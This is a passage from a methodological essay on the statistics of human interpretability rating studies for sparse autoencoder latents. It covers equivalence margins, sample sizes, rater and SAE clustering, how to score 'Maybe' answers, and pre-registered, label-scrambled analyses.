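An equivalence test makes the judgment explicit. Before the study, the organisers choose a margin, the largest difference they would ignore. They claim equivalence only if the whole 90% interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The gated study's interval extends to 0.26, so the study fails with a margin of 0.2 but passes with a margin of 0.3. The organisers have to choose the margin first because anyone who picks it after seeing the interval can always pass.

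If the organisers care only that the new design isn't worse, they need to check only the lower end of the interval. With a margin of 0.2, the gated SAEs then pass overall but still fail on the residual stream.

If two designs were truly equal and the standard deviation were again 1.03, a study would need about 230 pairs for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin of 0.2.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses paired comparisons to check whether a model's behaviour has changed. It fixes its equivalence bounds in advance and runs a null test on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A rating study can run a similar test on its existing ratings. The analyst randomly splits the ratings from one arm into two pretend arms, runs the planned comparison, and repeats this many times. If much more than 5% of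 the splits show a significant difference, the method or the code has a fault.

### Three designs with similar ratings

The JumpReLU study had 135 ratings for each of its three designs. For each possible answer ("Yes", "Maybe" or "No"), Rajamanoharan and colleagues treated every rating as either that answer or not, which gives a binomial interval for that answer's share. They found similar distributions of ratings for the three designs.

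A share near 60% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/135}$, or 4.2 points, so its 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. The interval for the gap between two such shares extends about 12 points either way, so a smaller observed gap would not be significant. The study would miss a true gap of 12 points about half the time, and the true gap would have to be about 17 points for the study to detect it 80% of the time.

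Comparing the intervals by eye is less sensitive still. If raters had answered "Yes" to 73 of the 135 latents from one design and 90 of the 135 from another, the intervals would run from 46% to 62% and from 59% to 75%. They would overlap, even though the gap of nearly 13 points would be significant (p = .03). Readers need an interval for the difference to tell whether two designs differ.

The abstract states that JumpReLU's better reconstruction "does not come at the cost of interpretability". The human ratings rule out a large loss of interpretability, but not a loss of five or ten points. With an equivalence margin of 10 points, the study could have shown equivalence only if the two shares had been almost identical, because the 90% interval for the gap between them extends 9.8 points either way. It would have needed about 410 ratings per design to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence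 between truly equal designs.

The team's automated scoring used 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and found a small but notable improvement from gated to JumpReLU SAEs. This is consistent with the tie in the human ratings, since 135 ratings could easily be too few to detect a small difference.

### Ratings that share a rater or an SAE

The binomial calculation treats the 135 ratings of a design as independent, but they came from only 27 SAEs and five raters. The true uncertainty may be larger or smaller than the formula gives, depending on what the ratings have in common and on the claim being made.

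The margin of error is larger when several ratings come from the same SAE. If one of the 27 SAEs trained badly, that hurts all five of its ratings, so they provide less information about the design than five ratings from different SAEs would. With a correlation of 0.1 between ratings of the same SAE, the margin around a 60% share grows from 8 points to about 10. The calculation is the same as for interval scores from the same unit.

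The effect of latents sharing a rater depends on the claim. Each rater judged 27 latents per design, so a lenient rater raises the share judged interpretable in each design. For a claim that "people find 60% of these latents interpretable", even a correlation of 0.05 between ratings by the same rater widens the margin of error from 8 points to nearly 13. For a claim about the gap between two designs, leniency cancels out, and the binomial formula overstates the uncertainty, though usually only slightly. With five raters whose true acceptance rates were 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the margin for the gap would shrink only from 11.7 points to 11.2.

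Leniency cancels only when a rater applies it equally to both arms. If some raters like the narrow latents that one design produces and others find them trivial, the gap between the arms differs from rater to rater, and having the same raters score more latents won't show what a new group of raters would think. The sample size for that question is the number of raters. With five raters, even if all of them favoured the same arm, a one-sided sign test across raters would give p = 1/32, or about .03.

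The size of such effects is hard to guess. Miller found that allowing for the grouping of questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. The remedies are old, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, describes all its routines as decades old.

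One remedy is to bootstrap whole groups, drawing SAEs with replacement and keeping all the ratings of each SAE drawn. Resampling raters in the same way works badly with only five, because five is too few to show how much raters vary. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which people compared interactive worlds built by coding agents, resamples the source videos but not its three raters. It states that its intervals apply to "this rater group".

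The analyst can also report each rater's result. In *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026), five microscopists compared two methods of cleaning up images without knowing which was which. Four of them preferred the same method in 68% to 86% of their comparisons, and the fifth's choices were no different from chance. An average of the five would have hidden this difference. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) checked whether its conclusion depended on any one of its four blinded raters. A study of latents can do this by leaving out each rater in turn, recalculating the gap, and reporting any case where the lead disappears.

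### What a "Maybe" is worth

Averaging "No", "Maybe" and "Yes" as 0, 1 and 2 assumes that "Maybe" lies exactly halfway between the other two. Two designs can then have the same average even when raters judged them very differently. The first two rows of the table are invented, and the others come from the transcoder study.

| Arm | Yes | Maybe | No | Average | "Yes" only | "Yes" or "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
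| Design A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Design B | 20 | 60 | 20 | 1.00 | 20% | 80% |
| Transcoder | 41 | 8 | 1 | 1.80 | 82% | 98% |
| SAE | 38 | 8 | 4 | 1.68 | 76% | 92% |

Designs A and B tie on average, but A wins by 30 points if only "Yes" counts and loses by 30 if "Maybe" counts as well. The transcoder leads the SAE by six points under both rules, so its small lead doesn't depend on how "Maybe" is scored. Reporting both percentages alongside the average adds only one line.

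The signed-rank test assumes less because it uses only the order of the differences by size, so a two-step difference needn't be twice a one-step difference. But it still treats a move from "No" to "Maybe" as equal to one from "Maybe" to "Yes". An analyst who doubts that can use the sign test, which counts only which latent won each pair. Of the eight pairs above, three were ties and the gated latents won four of the other five, which gives p = .19.

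All these methods treat a pair of "No" answers the same as a pair of "Yes" answers, since the difference is zero in both cases. The gated paper includes contingency tables, which distinguish the two kinds of tie by counting the pairs for each combination of answers.

### Settling the analysis before the key is opened

An analyst of the gated study could defend several tests. A one-sided test of all the pairs gives p = .060, a two-sided test about .12, and a test of the MLP pairs alone .003. Someone who had seen all three results could honestly believe that the third test had been the natural one to run. A dated plan, written while the arms are still labelled A and B, prevents this. It specifies one main comparison, the test, whether the test is one-sided, how zeros are treated, the value of a "Maybe" and the equivalence margin. The write-up should describe any other analysis as exploratory.

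*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), a blinded comparison of medical AI systems, presents the p-values from its primary analysis as central and the rest as robustness checks. It also reports dropping ratings that took under 10 seconds and keeping the completed comparisons of people who stopped partway.

A time limit like that could bias a study of latents. Raters may need only eight seconds for a latent that fires on the word "papers", and the rule would discard a correct "Yes", so an arm with many such latents would lose more correct ratings. Organisers who want a time limit should set it from a pilot, drop both members of a pair when either one breaks it, and report how many ratings each arm lost. The plan also has to cover pairs in which one page failed to load, and it should keep control pages and repeated pages out of the main comparison.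 *Video2World* left its 12 unannounced repeats out of both the ratings and the intervals, and its raters gave the same answer on only eight of them.

The analyst can write and debug the whole analysis on the real ratings without learning the result. The keyholder first makes a copy of the sheet and tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two arm labels. The analyst works on this scrambled copy, where any lead for one arm is due to chance.

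Scrambling the labels also provides a significance test. After the keyholder opens the key, the analyst calculates the real difference and then scrambles the labels 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of scrambled copies with a difference at least as large as the real one. If several raters judged latents from the same two SAEs, one coin toss should decide whether to swap the labels in all of those pairs, so that the test accounts for the SAEs they share.
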